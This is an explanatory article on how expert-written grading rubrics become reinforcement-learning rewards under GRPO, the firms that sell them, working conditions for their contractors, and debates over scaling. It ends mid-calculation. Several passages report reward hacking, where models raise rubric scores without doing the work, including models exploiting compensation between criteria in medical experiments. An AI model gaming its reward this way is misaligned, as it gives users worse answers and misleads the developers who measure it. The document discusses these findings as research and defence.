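# Paying experts to write grading rubrics for reinforcement learning, and whether it scales

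## How a grading rubric becomes a training signal

AI developers pay physicians, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write tasks for language models, along with grading rubrics for scoring the models' answers. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points attached, for judging answers to one task. Developers mostly buy this work through training-data firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit the professionals and manage the writing. The rubrics are used in reinforcement learning, a stage of model development in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

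Some observers expect the use of expert-written rubrics to grow along with spending on computing power. Others take the need for them as a sign that current models cannot learn for themselves, and still others expect models to take over writing them. All of them are discussing the same training method, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Learning from scored attempts

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to assign a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of the random draw, asking the model the same question sixteen times usually gives sixteen different answers. Some are better than others, and reinforcement learning uses those differences in quality.

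For each training task, the model writes a group of answers, and a separate grader gives each one a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. The model never receives a correct answer to copy, so training can strengthen only behaviour that already appears in some of its attempts. This affects how difficult experts should make their tasks.

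"High" and "low" need a reference point. The usual method in published rubric experiments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, relied on a second model of similar size to estimate how good an answer one should expect. GRPO does without the second model and compares each answer with the others in its group. The comparison yields a quantity called the advantage:

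advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. An answer's advantage is positive if it beat its group's average and negative if it fell short. The further the advantage is from zero, the more the training program raises or lowers that answer's probability. To limit these changes, the program stops rewarding a change once an answer's probability has moved more than a set proportion in one update, and a penalty term discourages the model from moving far from an earlier copy of itself. The DeepSeekMath experiments used groups of 64 answers per question, and several later experiments used 8 or 16.

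### What a program can check

In mathematics and programming, ordinary software can grade answers, and researchers call the resulting scores verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this way. The model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers, far more than human graders could read. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

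A physician reading an answer to a worried patient considers whether it gets the urgency right, asks for the missing facts, warns against anything dangerous, and lets a frightened person find the important sentence. A lawyer reviewing a lease has to spot the missing cap on liability, judge which problems matter to this client, and propose wording that the other side might accept. Two excellent reviews of the same lease may share hardly a sentence, so a program can't grade them by matching them to a reference text.

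Before rubrics, developers handled such work mainly with preference reward models. People picked the better of two answers, a model learned to predict their choices, and its prediction served as the reward. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview in his newsletter, that this method needs many comparisons and reduces every aspect of quality to a single label. The reward model may also learn to favor incidental features such as length or formatting. For a related reason, DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks. It had seen models in long training runs find ways to raise the score without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. In one later training stage of 1,700 steps, it used preference rewards only in the last 400. The company also conceded that a dependable reward was hard to build for tasks such as writing.

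### From criteria to a single number

Rubrics are an attempt to build one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, broke the judgement of an answer into criteria. A criterion is one checkable statement, which an answer either meets or fails. A judge model, meaning a language model separate from the one in training, receives the question, the answer and the criterion, and returns a verdict of 1 or 0. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is a weighted sum:

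reward = (total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

The division puts every reward between 0 and 1, so a task with twenty criteria does not count for more than a task with seven. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also observed that the automatic check in mathematics is a special case of the same formula, with one criterion of weight 1 and a program in place of the judge. One rubric can combine both kinds of grading. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a tag on each criterion determines whether software compares the answer with a stored value, such as an option letter or a time, or a judge model grades it.

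Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness and correct information, trained a worse model than rubrics specific to each question, because generic criteria miss what a particular question requires. Every new task therefore needs its own rubric, which creates the demand for expert labour. Language models wrote the rubrics in that experiment, working from reference answers, but the number of rubrics needed is the same whoever writes them. A finished rubric can grade any number of attempts without taking more of its author's time. With 16 answers per question and 7 to 20 criteria per rubric, as in the Scale AI work, one pass over one question takes between 112 and 320 verdicts if the judge takes criteria separately.

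The judge is the least reliable part of this process. Wolfe lists several known biases of language models as judges, including scoring longer answers and their own text too highly, and grading poorly on questions they could not have answered themselves. Asking the judge to check a narrow criterion instead of giving an overall mark reduces these biases but does not remove them.

Some laboratories depart from yes-or-no verdicts and plain addition. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, had the judge score each criterion from 0 to 4 and then took the weighted average. They were training a research assistant, a model that searches documents and writes reports. The average made up half of its reward, and format, citations and use of search tools made up the rest. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines a complication with graded scores. If a judge's scores run from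 0.1 to 0.9 on one criterion and only from 0.4 to 0.6 on another, then meeting the first criterion moves the reward four times as far, even if the rubric gives both the same weight. Gunjal and colleagues also tested giving the judge the whole rubric at once and asking for a single mark out of ten. That version did best in their comparison, but it hid how much each criterion counted. Adding or averaging the scores remains the default.

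Rubrics also need a way to mark an answer down. In the formula that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes as standard, a harmful feature has a negative weight:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met − weights of penalties incurred) ÷ (total of the positive weights)

Any result below 0 counts as 0, and any result above 1 as 1.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever." Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for advising an urgent medical examination if the baby is under three months old, 3 for asking the baby's age and temperature, and 2 for listing warning signs that call for emergency care. It deducts 4 points for recommending aspirin, which is unsafe for children. The maximum score is 10. The model writes four answers, and the judge grades each one against the rubric.

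| Answer | What the judge finds | Points | Reward | Reward minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | examination, age and temperature, warning signs | 10 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.18 |
| B | examination, age and temperature | 8 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.59 |
| C | examination only | 5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.29 |
| D | examination, but also aspirin | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.47 |

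The average reward is 0.6, and subtracting it from each reward gives the advantages. The last column divides these by the standard deviation, about 0.34, to complete the GRPO formula. After the update, the model is more likely to produce text like A and B and less likely to produce text like C and D. Answer C becomes less likely even though it contained the most important piece of advice, because the other answers scored higher on average. If the other three had all scored 0.1, the update would have made C more likely.

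Now suppose all four answers score 0.8. Every score equals the average, so the differences are all zero and the update doesn't push the model in any direction. The same happens if all four score 0 or 1. The spread is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) names the effect advantage collapse and notes that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while it happens. Ties are common when rewards only mark answers right or wrong. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with eight answers per question. Tied groups occurred in 58.77% of its 16,882 training steps, and the share rose during training.

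A rubric with many criteria makes exact ties less likely, because answers of similar quality can meet different criteria and earn different points. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on one scale, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a side effect. When the answers' scores hardly differ, the divisor is small and the advantages grow. Suppose three answers score 0.8 and one scores 1.0. The best answer leads the average by only 0.15, yet its normalised advantage is +1.73, larger than the +1.18 that answer A earned with a lead of 0.4. If the judge awarded the best answer's last 2 points by mistake, the training program reinforces that mistake more strongly than it reinforced a real difference in quality.

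Adding up points also lets an answer make up for missing critical advice by meeting lesser criteria. Suppose answer E asks the baby's age and lists the warning signs but never advises an examination. It earns 3 + 2 points and a reward of 0.5, the same as answer C. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation and reports that models exploited it in medical experiments. As a remedy, the paper tests grouping related criteria so that a group counts only when an answer meets every criterion in it. If the examination and the absence of aspirin form one group, worth 5 + 4 points, and the other two criteria form another, worth 3 + 2, then C scores 9 out of 14, or 0.64, and E scores 5 out of 14, or 0.36. But B drops to 0.64 and ties with C, because meeting half of the lesser group earns nothing. Grouping protects the critical advice but loses some of the fine gradation that made rubrics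 attractive for training.

Other differences between formulas matter less than they seem to. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) awards a penalty's points to answers that avoid it and includes those points in the divisor. The four answers in the table then score 1.0, 0.86, 0.64 and 0.36, which looks more lenient, but their normalised advantages are still +1.18, +0.59, −0.29 and −1.47 because every reward has been shifted and scaled in the same way. The formulas produce different advantages only when the floor at zero applies. An answer that lists warning signs and recommends aspirin totals −2 points, which the floor raises to 0, the same reward as an empty answer. If avoidance earns credit, the empty answer scores 0.29 and the dangerous one 0.14, so training can distinguish them.

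### Surge AI's required, bonus and penalty criteria

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe how Surge AI builds rubrics for training. Their formula sorts criteria into three classes in place of giving each one a weight:

reward = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated)

The developer chooses α and β, which are numbers zero or larger. In the fever rubric, the examination and the question about age could be required, the warning signs a bonus, and aspirin a penalty. With illustrative values of 0.2 for α and 0.4 for β, answer A scores 1.2, B scores 1.0, C scores 0.5 and D scores 0.1. B gets full marks because it meets every requirement, and the bonus raises A's reward above 1.

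Mehta and colleagues want bonus criteria to add reward without punishing answers that omit them, and penalty criteria to punish violations without rewarding answers that merely avoid them. This is true of the reward itself, but the distinction mostly disappears under GRPO, where only differences within a group count. When one answer earns a bonus, the group's average rises, and the advantage of an answer without the bonus falls just as if it had lost points. The formula still sets the relative weights of the criteria. Each required criterion is worth one divided by the number of required criteria, so it counts for 0.1 in a rubric with ten of them and 0.025 in a rubric with forty, whatever its importance to the user.

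For the main experiment, the firm set both α and β to zero and made every criterion required, which reduces the reward to the fraction of criteria met. Treating criteria equally is easier to defend here than in medicine, because the tasks in ComplexConstraints, which the paper introduces, test whether a model can follow many instructions at once, and the user needs every one of them followed. The median task has 19 criteria, so missing one lowers the reward by about 5%. An answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria earns 0.93 and one that meets 15 earns 0.5, whereas a pass-or-fail grade would give both zero.

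### Writing one rubric

ComplexConstraints has 1,000 training tasks and a separate public test of 75 tasks with 1,559 criteria. Business writing makes up 39% of the training tasks and scheduling 22%. There is no medical category, but the production method is general enough to illustrate with the fever question.

An expert in the field starts by writing the task from scratch, along with a reference answer. The expert uses the reference answer to write the grading criteria and, later, to test them. For the fever question, a paediatrician might write a short reply that opens with the baby's age, gives the threshold for going to hospital, and ends with the signs that should prompt an emergency call.

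Before drafting any criteria, the rubric writer reads several model answers to the task and restates in plain words what the user is asking for and why. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric that takes the request at face value would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. A human marker who made that error would misjudge one answer, but in training the error repeats over every attempt and teaches the model to follow the literal request over its context. The parent with the feverish baby writes only five words and probably wants to know whether to leave for the hospital now, so a rubric that rewards an essay about fever would teach the model to give the wrong kind of answer.

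Surge AI's team found that taking the standard advice to test only one thing per criterion literally spoils the signal. They aim for the smallest unit that still means something, which they call "maximum viable atomicity". If the author of the fever rubric splits its 5-point criterion into "mentions a doctor" and "mentions today", the sentence "There is no need to see a doctor today" satisfies both, and a dangerous answer gets full marks. A criterion as broad as "gives safe advice" leaves the whole medical judgement to the judge model. "Advises having a baby under three months examined urgently" is about the right size, since an answer can't satisfy it while advising the opposite.

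Next, the author tests each criterion by grading the reference answer by hand and comparing the verdict with the judge's. When the two disagree, the author checks whether the wording is ambiguous and revises it. In one of the paper's cases, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The author rewrote the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words, and the disagreement went away. One working rule drawn from such cases is to put the correct fact into the criterion itself, so that the judge compares the answer with it instead of recalling it. In the fever rubric, that means stating the age and the temperature threshold. This also helps with the judge's weakness on questions it could not answer alone.

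Agreement on a good answer proves little, because a judge that passes everything would agree too. The author then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict also changes. For example, the author might change "Take her to hospital now" to "take her to hospital if the fever lasts three days". If the judge still passes the answer, it is responding to the word "hospital", and the criterion needs tighter wording. The team regards this step as a defence against reward hacking, because training is efficient at finding and exploiting errors in a reward.

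In that defence, the rubric's author tests the judge on one answer and a few edits of it, but training generates a stream of answers that no author has seen, all moving towards whatever the judge accepts. Mehta and colleagues compared answers from before and after training on a sample of held-out tasks, looking for hollow phrases that echoed a criterion and for padding that could exploit a judge's bias towards length. They found no systematic decline in quality. They also used a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, from a different family than the small Qwen model in training, which makes shared blind spots less likely. These are sensible precautions, but the inspection was qualitative, it covered a single training run, and the firm that sells the rubrics carried it out.

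A second expert then reviews the rubric independently, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. This catches errors that the judge tests cannot, because an author and a judge can agree on a criterion that is medically wrong, and neither will notice a warning that the rubric leaves out. Only somebody who knows the field can spot that the fever rubric has no penalty for, say, advising an adult dose of another medicine. Each rubric therefore takes the time of two trained people, occasionally three. Mehta and colleagues report gains from training on about 900 of the tasks, but they did not test which of these steps produced the gains, and they list this as an open question. The order of work comes from a firm's practical experience, and each step is plausible, but most have not been tested individually.

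The last step is to tune the task's difficulty. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Task writers therefore run strong models on the task while they write it, and adjust it until those models succeed some of the time. On the public test, in a leaderboard snapshot of June 2026, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks. A long rubric makes a complete pass rare almost by itself. A model that met each of twenty criteria 95% of the time, independently, would meet all twenty only about 36% of the time.

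In the published experiment, Surge AI tuned its tasks against a frontier model and then trained a much smaller one, with 4 billion weights. Under pass-or-fail grading, the small model would probably have failed most tasks on every attempt and learned very little. Credit for each criterion let it learn from tasks designed for a much stronger model, since even before training it met 57.9% of the criteria on the held-out tasks. Tasks that become too easy are a harder problem to design around. As models improve, more of their attempts meet every criterion of an existing rubric, the rewards for a group of attempts converge, and the rubric stops producing a signal, however carefully it was written. Developers who want to keep training in that field then need harder tasks and new rubrics.

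## The firms that hire the experts

Most of the firms that supply these rubrics started in another business. Scale AI labelled data, Mercor recruited programmers, and Handshake ran a job site for college graduates. They moved into professional work when AI developers began asking for it, and within about two years investors valued the largest sellers at $20 billion or more.

### From labelling to professional work

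Data labellers mark raw material with what a model is supposed to learn from it. They might outline the cars in a photograph or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Much of this work takes more patience than training, and some of it continues unchanged. A former online tutor, whose employer had replaced him with a chatbot, told the journalist Josh Dzieza that he listened to recorded conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped talking.

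Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. In his account, thousands of people working for firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI wrote sample replies for ChatGPT and graded its answers. The resulting chatbots sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work, and around the end of 2024 people in the industry began to worry that progress would stall. Programming was the exception, because software can check code. Nobody had an equivalent test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies spent billions of dollars having professionals write down what a good one contains.

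The firms now recruit for almost any occupation. Dzieza found listings for chefs, archivists, private investigators, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, and one for experts in the humour of North American teenagers. But demand is more concentrated than the listings suggest. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN in early 2026 that the company hires mostly software engineers, followed by specialists in finance, medicine and law, as Gold reported in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. An analyst at PitchBook, which tracks private investment, estimated in the same article that the whole market was worth at least $17 billion.

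### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Until the middle of 2025, Scale AI was the best-known seller of training data, and its customers included Google and OpenAI. On 12 June 2025 it announced an investment of $14.35 billion from Meta, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale. Meta got 49% of the company, at a valuation of more than $29 billion, up from $13.8 billion a year earlier. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, went to work on Meta's AI research and kept a seat on Scale's board.

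Meta's shares carry no votes, as Axios reported in *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Scale's other customers worried more about what Meta could learn from their orders. The tasks a laboratory orders show which skills its models lack and which ones it plans to improve next. Scale's founder now worked for Meta, a competitor, which was also getting priority access to Scale's data operations, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that several laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale to keep Meta away from the data they wanted most. Scale kept some contracts and still produces tests for models.

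Surge AI was already gaining on Scale before the deal. Kourabi and Patel estimated its revenue in January 2026 at close to $1 billion a year, and they believe it also sells to the Chinese laboratories Moonshot and Z.ai. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) puts Turing's value at $2.2 billion and Surge's at $25 billion. Turing's products include imitation websites where models practise using a computer.

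Handshake was the last of these firms to enter the market and has grown the fastest. It had run its job site for about a decade before it started selling AI training work in 2025. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges* (2026) reports that this business's annualized revenue had reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and between $5 million and $10 million a year earlier. Handshake could recruit workers from its own job site. In August 2025 the site carried over 16% fewer job postings than a year before, and each posting drew 26% more applications, so many educated people on it were looking for any paid work.

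### Mercor's growth and its revenue figures

Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha were 19 when they founded Mercor in 2023 to help start-ups hire programmers overseas, using language models to read résumés and conduct interviews. In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, Dzieza and Hayden Field reported in The Verge. So many AI developers made similar requests that Mercor turned training data into its main business, and it was ready to take orders from the laboratories that left Scale a year later.

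In October 2025 Mercor raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion. In July 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was negotiating to raise money at twice that valuation. It had also bought Deeptune, a start-up backed by Foody that builds copies of business software for AI agents to practise in. On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (CNA, 2026).

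The same day, Foody wrote on X that Mercor's run rate had grown from $1 million to $3 billion in 27 months. A run rate is recent revenue scaled to a full year, and this one is based on a single month of $250 million in gross sales, a figure NDTV also took from his post. The Information, whose reporters saw the company's financial documents, published a second set of figures in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The two sets can be compared once they are converted to monthly amounts.

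| Period | Published figure | Average per month | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | about $361 million gross, worked back from the growth rate | $30 million | documents seen by The Information |
| Early 2026 | run rate above $500 million | above $42 million | Foody, in Gold |
| January to June 2026 | $614 million gross | $102 million | documents seen by The Information |
| Latest month before 10 November 2026 | $250 million gross | $250 million | Foody, in NDTV |

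The numbers are consistent with each other if sales grew very quickly through the spring and kept growing into the autumn. But they all come from Mercor, which, as a private company, does not have to publish audited accounts.

They are also gross figures, so they include the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. Suppose a laboratory pays $100 for an hour of a lawyer's time and the lawyer receives $70. Gross revenue is $100, but the firm has only $30 to cover its staff, its computing and any profit. Mercor may keep a similar share. In early 2026 Foody put payments to experts at more than $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year, when the run rate was a little over $500 million. Roughly 70% of the money was therefore going to experts, though both numbers are lower bounds and the true share could differ. If experts were still receiving that share in November, Mercor would be keeping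 about $800 million of its $3 billion in gross revenue. The $20 billion valuation is less than seven times gross revenue but about 25 times the amount Mercor would be keeping.

In his announcement of the funding, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Foody refers to more than five million experts in Mercor's network. Dzieza reported in March that, by the company's count, about 30,000 professionals worked on the platform each week. Most of the five million probably signed up but had no work in a given week.

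Despite its growth, Mercor earned about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from makers of AI models. It told potential investors that its leading customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Foody, who says Mercor now has more than 100 customers, wants to sell the same services to ordinary companies that train their own AI agents.

### The work as workers describe it

Most of the people Dzieza interviewed feared reprisals and asked for pseudonyms. One of them, Katya, had moved into content marketing for its stability and then watched AI automate much of it. A LinkedIn post led her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her résumé. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

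On Katya's first project, several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. A task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Katya liked the work and thought the pay was good. The project stopped two days after she joined, and some days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a new apartment.

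Other workers grade the rubrics, apply them to chatbot answers, or write out the reasoning behind an ideal answer step by step. Some create the material for tasks. Mercor puts lawyers, bankers or consultants into teams that act out a project at an invented company, such as a mining business deciding whether to enter the data-centre market. Each team produces a hundred or more emails, forecasts and presentations. One worker recalled working 16-hour days at this stage. A separate team then uses the files to write tasks that a model fails, along with their rubrics.

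Finding tasks that a model fails becomes harder each time the model improves. On a later project that closely resembled her first, Katya had to find requests that the model failed, in the same amount of time and for less money. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that requirements rose while deadlines got shorter and pay fell. One retail specialist's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half.

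Projects can also end at any moment. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes, in an essay excerpted by Longreads, that seven projects on four platforms hired and then dropped her between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". New work may arrive in the evening with no indication of how much there is. Dzieza quotes one worker who asked colleagues how long a batch would last, and another who answered, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not."

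Insightful, the monitoring program, logs working time to the second. If a worker types nothing for several minutes, a message asks whether he or she has been working. Mercor may refuse to pay for time that the program classes as unproductive. The training-data firms say such software records hours accurately and catches people who let AI do their work, but it does not always do either. Chris, a television writer, had seen slow colleagues disappear from projects, so he switched the timer off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over. The retail specialist switched the timer off and asked two chatbots to suggest requests that they would fail, then used another to make the text look human. A Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged to Katherine Bindley of The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint reprinted, that the company had caught some contractors using AI. As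 a result, some criteria that a laboratory buys as expert judgement may come from a model, and the recorded hours understate how long the work takes.

Workers disagree about whether they are training their own replacements. Katie Williams, a video editor, told Bindley that she jokes with friends about teaching AI to take her job. Peter Valdes-Dapena, an automotive journalist whose employer laid him off in 2024, worries about further job losses but thinks that refusing the work would not stop them. He also thinks the work has improved his writing. A documentary director whom Dzieza quotes compared the job to digging his own grave with a borrowed shovel. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who takes the work in slow months, came away doubting that AI will replace lawyers. Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, writes questions for Mercor based on cases she has seen. She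 hopes that AI will take over forms and note-taking so that doctors can spend more time with patients.

The people with a profession to fall back on seem the most content, while Chris, whose only income is AI training, is among the least content. Reporters chose these interviewees, and most of the critical accounts concern Mercor, so the accounts show that the practices exist but not how common they are across the industry.

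Some objections concern ownership. Laura Kittel, an academic, read her Mercor contract as giving an unnamed client free use of her existing and future papers. When she tried to change the terms, Melvin told her by email that she could not. Mercor says they cover only material that a worker chooses to use on a project.

### The breach of March 2026

In late March 2026, hackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials from systems that installed it. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected, its spokeswoman confirmed to Fortune (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data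 Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts on file with the state of Massachusetts.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and other laboratories began to review theirs, according to WIRED reporting summarised in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. The laboratories had faced a similar problem with Scale. A firm that works for several competitors holds information about all of them, and both investors and intruders can gain access to it.

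When it closed its investigation in June, Mercor (2026) said the breach had exposed sensitive information about only a small fraction of its experts and had very little effect on customers. It added that all frontier laboratories had since increased their work with the company. Two weeks later, Dina still described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach. Both accounts can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier laboratory or if Meta had quietly returned. The revenue figures favour the company's broader point. Average monthly revenue for the first half of 2026 was more than double the level Foody had claimed early in the year, which would be hard to explain if several large customers had left in April.

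### Secrecy and the public evidence

Workers know projects by code names and the buyer only as "the client". Those who work out which company it is are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project. Under one Mercor agreement, they may say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. In public forums, workers replace a project's code name with another, so that a project named Raven becomes Poe.

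Laboratories have reason to insist on secrecy, because a rival that saw their rubrics would learn what they are training for and how they define good work. As a result, outsiders know far more about the sellers' valuations than about the rubrics they sell. Laboratories do not publish how many expert-written rubrics they buy or how much those rubrics improved a given model. Surge AI, one of the sellers, ran the most detailed experiment on expert-written training rubrics, but it used a much smaller model than the ones its customers build.

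Even basic financial facts are uncertain. TBPN Digest's *Meta to pay ~$15B for 49% stake in Scale AI* (2025) puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, whereas Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion. Revenue is also a poor measure of spending on rubrics, because the firms also sell video captions, voice recordings and conversation ratings and do not publish a breakdown.

### What laboratories make themselves

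Some AI laboratories do part of this work themselves. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, partly to avoid paying the sellers' margins, and runs contractors' work through an internal platform called Feather. Elon Musk's xAI has recruited its own "AI tutors" since it began. Buying the work and doing it in-house often overlap. Mercor reports that many of its customers have experts work on the customer's platform, so a physician recruited by Mercor may spend the whole day writing criteria in a laboratory's own software.

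Programming needs fewer experts because laboratories can automatically turn existing work into tasks. A script finds a past change to a public software project, along with the tests its programmers wrote. The model then tries to make the same change, and the tests grade its attempt. DeepSeek took 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to train its V3.2 model.

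Office work has no such ready-made tests, but companies have tried to collect data on it from their own staff. In April 2026 Meta began recording its employees' workplace activity in detail to improve its models. It paused the programme in June after employees' data became visible across the company, as TechSpot reported in *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026).

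## The view that expert rubrics can grow alongside compute

Brendan Foody of Mercor thinks the lack of ready-made tests for most office work is now the main obstacle to using AI throughout the economy. Mechanize, a start-up that builds training tasks from real software, argues that, given the price of computing, laboratories should pay far more for each task. If both are right, spending on expert-written rubrics can keep rising for as long as spending on chips does.

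Both companies sell what they recommend, which is a good reason to check their reasoning but doesn't make it wrong. Mercor's valuation depends on continued demand for tasks, and Mechanize's essay ends with an advertisement for engineers to build them.

### A test for every kind of work

An eval is a set of tasks with a way of grading them, and it can be used to measure a model or train it. In *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, Foody (2025) thinks reinforcement learning has become so effective that "models will be able to saturate any evaluation", meaning that they will reach the top of its scale. If so, what AI agents can do depends on which evals exist, and most existing ones come from academic research and cover little of what businesses pay for. Foody proposes rubrics for work that a program cannot grade, such as an investment memo or a legal brief.

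Foody compares the economics to those of software. A banker may analyse a new company's files every few weeks and do much the same work each time. In an October 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler), he said that bankers will teach a model to do the analysis once and then run it as often as they like. Teaching the model is a fixed cost, which the laboratory can spread over a huge number of users. Foody gives the same reason for paying poets $150 an hour.

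Foody expects demand for experts to grow even if each skill needs teaching only once, because every improvement in the models moves the experts on to harder work. He told Cowen that models will soon do perhaps 50% or 75% of what experts do, but will struggle with the remaining 25% for a very long time. When he announced Mercor's latest funding, he wrote that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He counted more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with work that nobody has yet tested a model on, and added that every company has its own systems and standards.

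In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a recorded talk from 2026, Foody said that current training mostly misses long projects and work done with other people. Few agents train on anything that takes over ten hours, and he wants tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. Most people tell him that 60% or 70% of their tasks involve somebody else, but he guesses that only about 1% of evals test this.

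Foody says people should do this work instead of models because "you need humans, almost definitionally, to measure what is beyond the frontier". He thinks that if a laboratory asked Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to write criteria for its own mistakes, about half of the criteria might be wrong, which is too much noise for training. He allows exceptions for mathematics, some programming, and computer security, where an attacking agent can test a defending one. A weak model can also learn from tasks that a stronger model writes. In other fields, he says, the knowledge is often not written down. He gave Cowen the example of law, where only experienced lawyers know the right approach to many problems.

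The need for so many evals also depends on skills not carrying over from one kind of work to another. If training on contracts made a model good at tax, laboratories could buy far fewer rubrics. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis from Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, supports Foody on this point. It argues that skills learned through reinforcement learning still carry over only to a limited extent, so automating AI research alone may require training data for most parts of that work. It also expects AI eventually to discover learning methods that need no more examples than a person does, which would remove much of the demand. Foody does not expect this soon. Lenny's Newsletter, which also interviewed him, lists among his views that human-level AI and superintelligence are "not happening anytime soon".

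"Any evaluation" is too strong, even by Foody's account. At the Sequoia event he said that the ideal task is one a model fails on a single attempt but gets right once or twice in sixteen, so a model learns very little from an eval far beyond its ability. Mercor's demonstration also stopped well short of saturation. After training on 1,800 tasks, GLM 4.7, an open model from Z.ai, raised its score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. That is a large gain for a small number of tasks, but the model still failed nearly three-quarters of the test. Saturation is a reasonable description of what has happened in competition mathematics, but it is still a forecast for professional work.

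Cowen also raised the problem of taste, which Immanuel Kant, in Cowen's paraphrase, defined as what no rubric can capture. Foody answered that people with good taste could instead supply preference rewards, the older method whose weaknesses helped push laboratories towards rubrics. Foody's case is therefore stronger for work such as financial analysis, where experts can say what they want, than for poetry.

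### Mechanize's arithmetic

Foody explains why laboratories might need a great many tasks, but not how much each one is worth. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, addressed that question for Mechanize. A laboratory with a fixed budget can buy a few carefully made tasks or many cheap ones, which programs can generate in bulk. The cheap ones resemble each other more and give the model less useful feedback. But the laboratory pays for the computing either way, and Erdil and colleagues estimated how much that costs:

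compute cost per run = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts per task

500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

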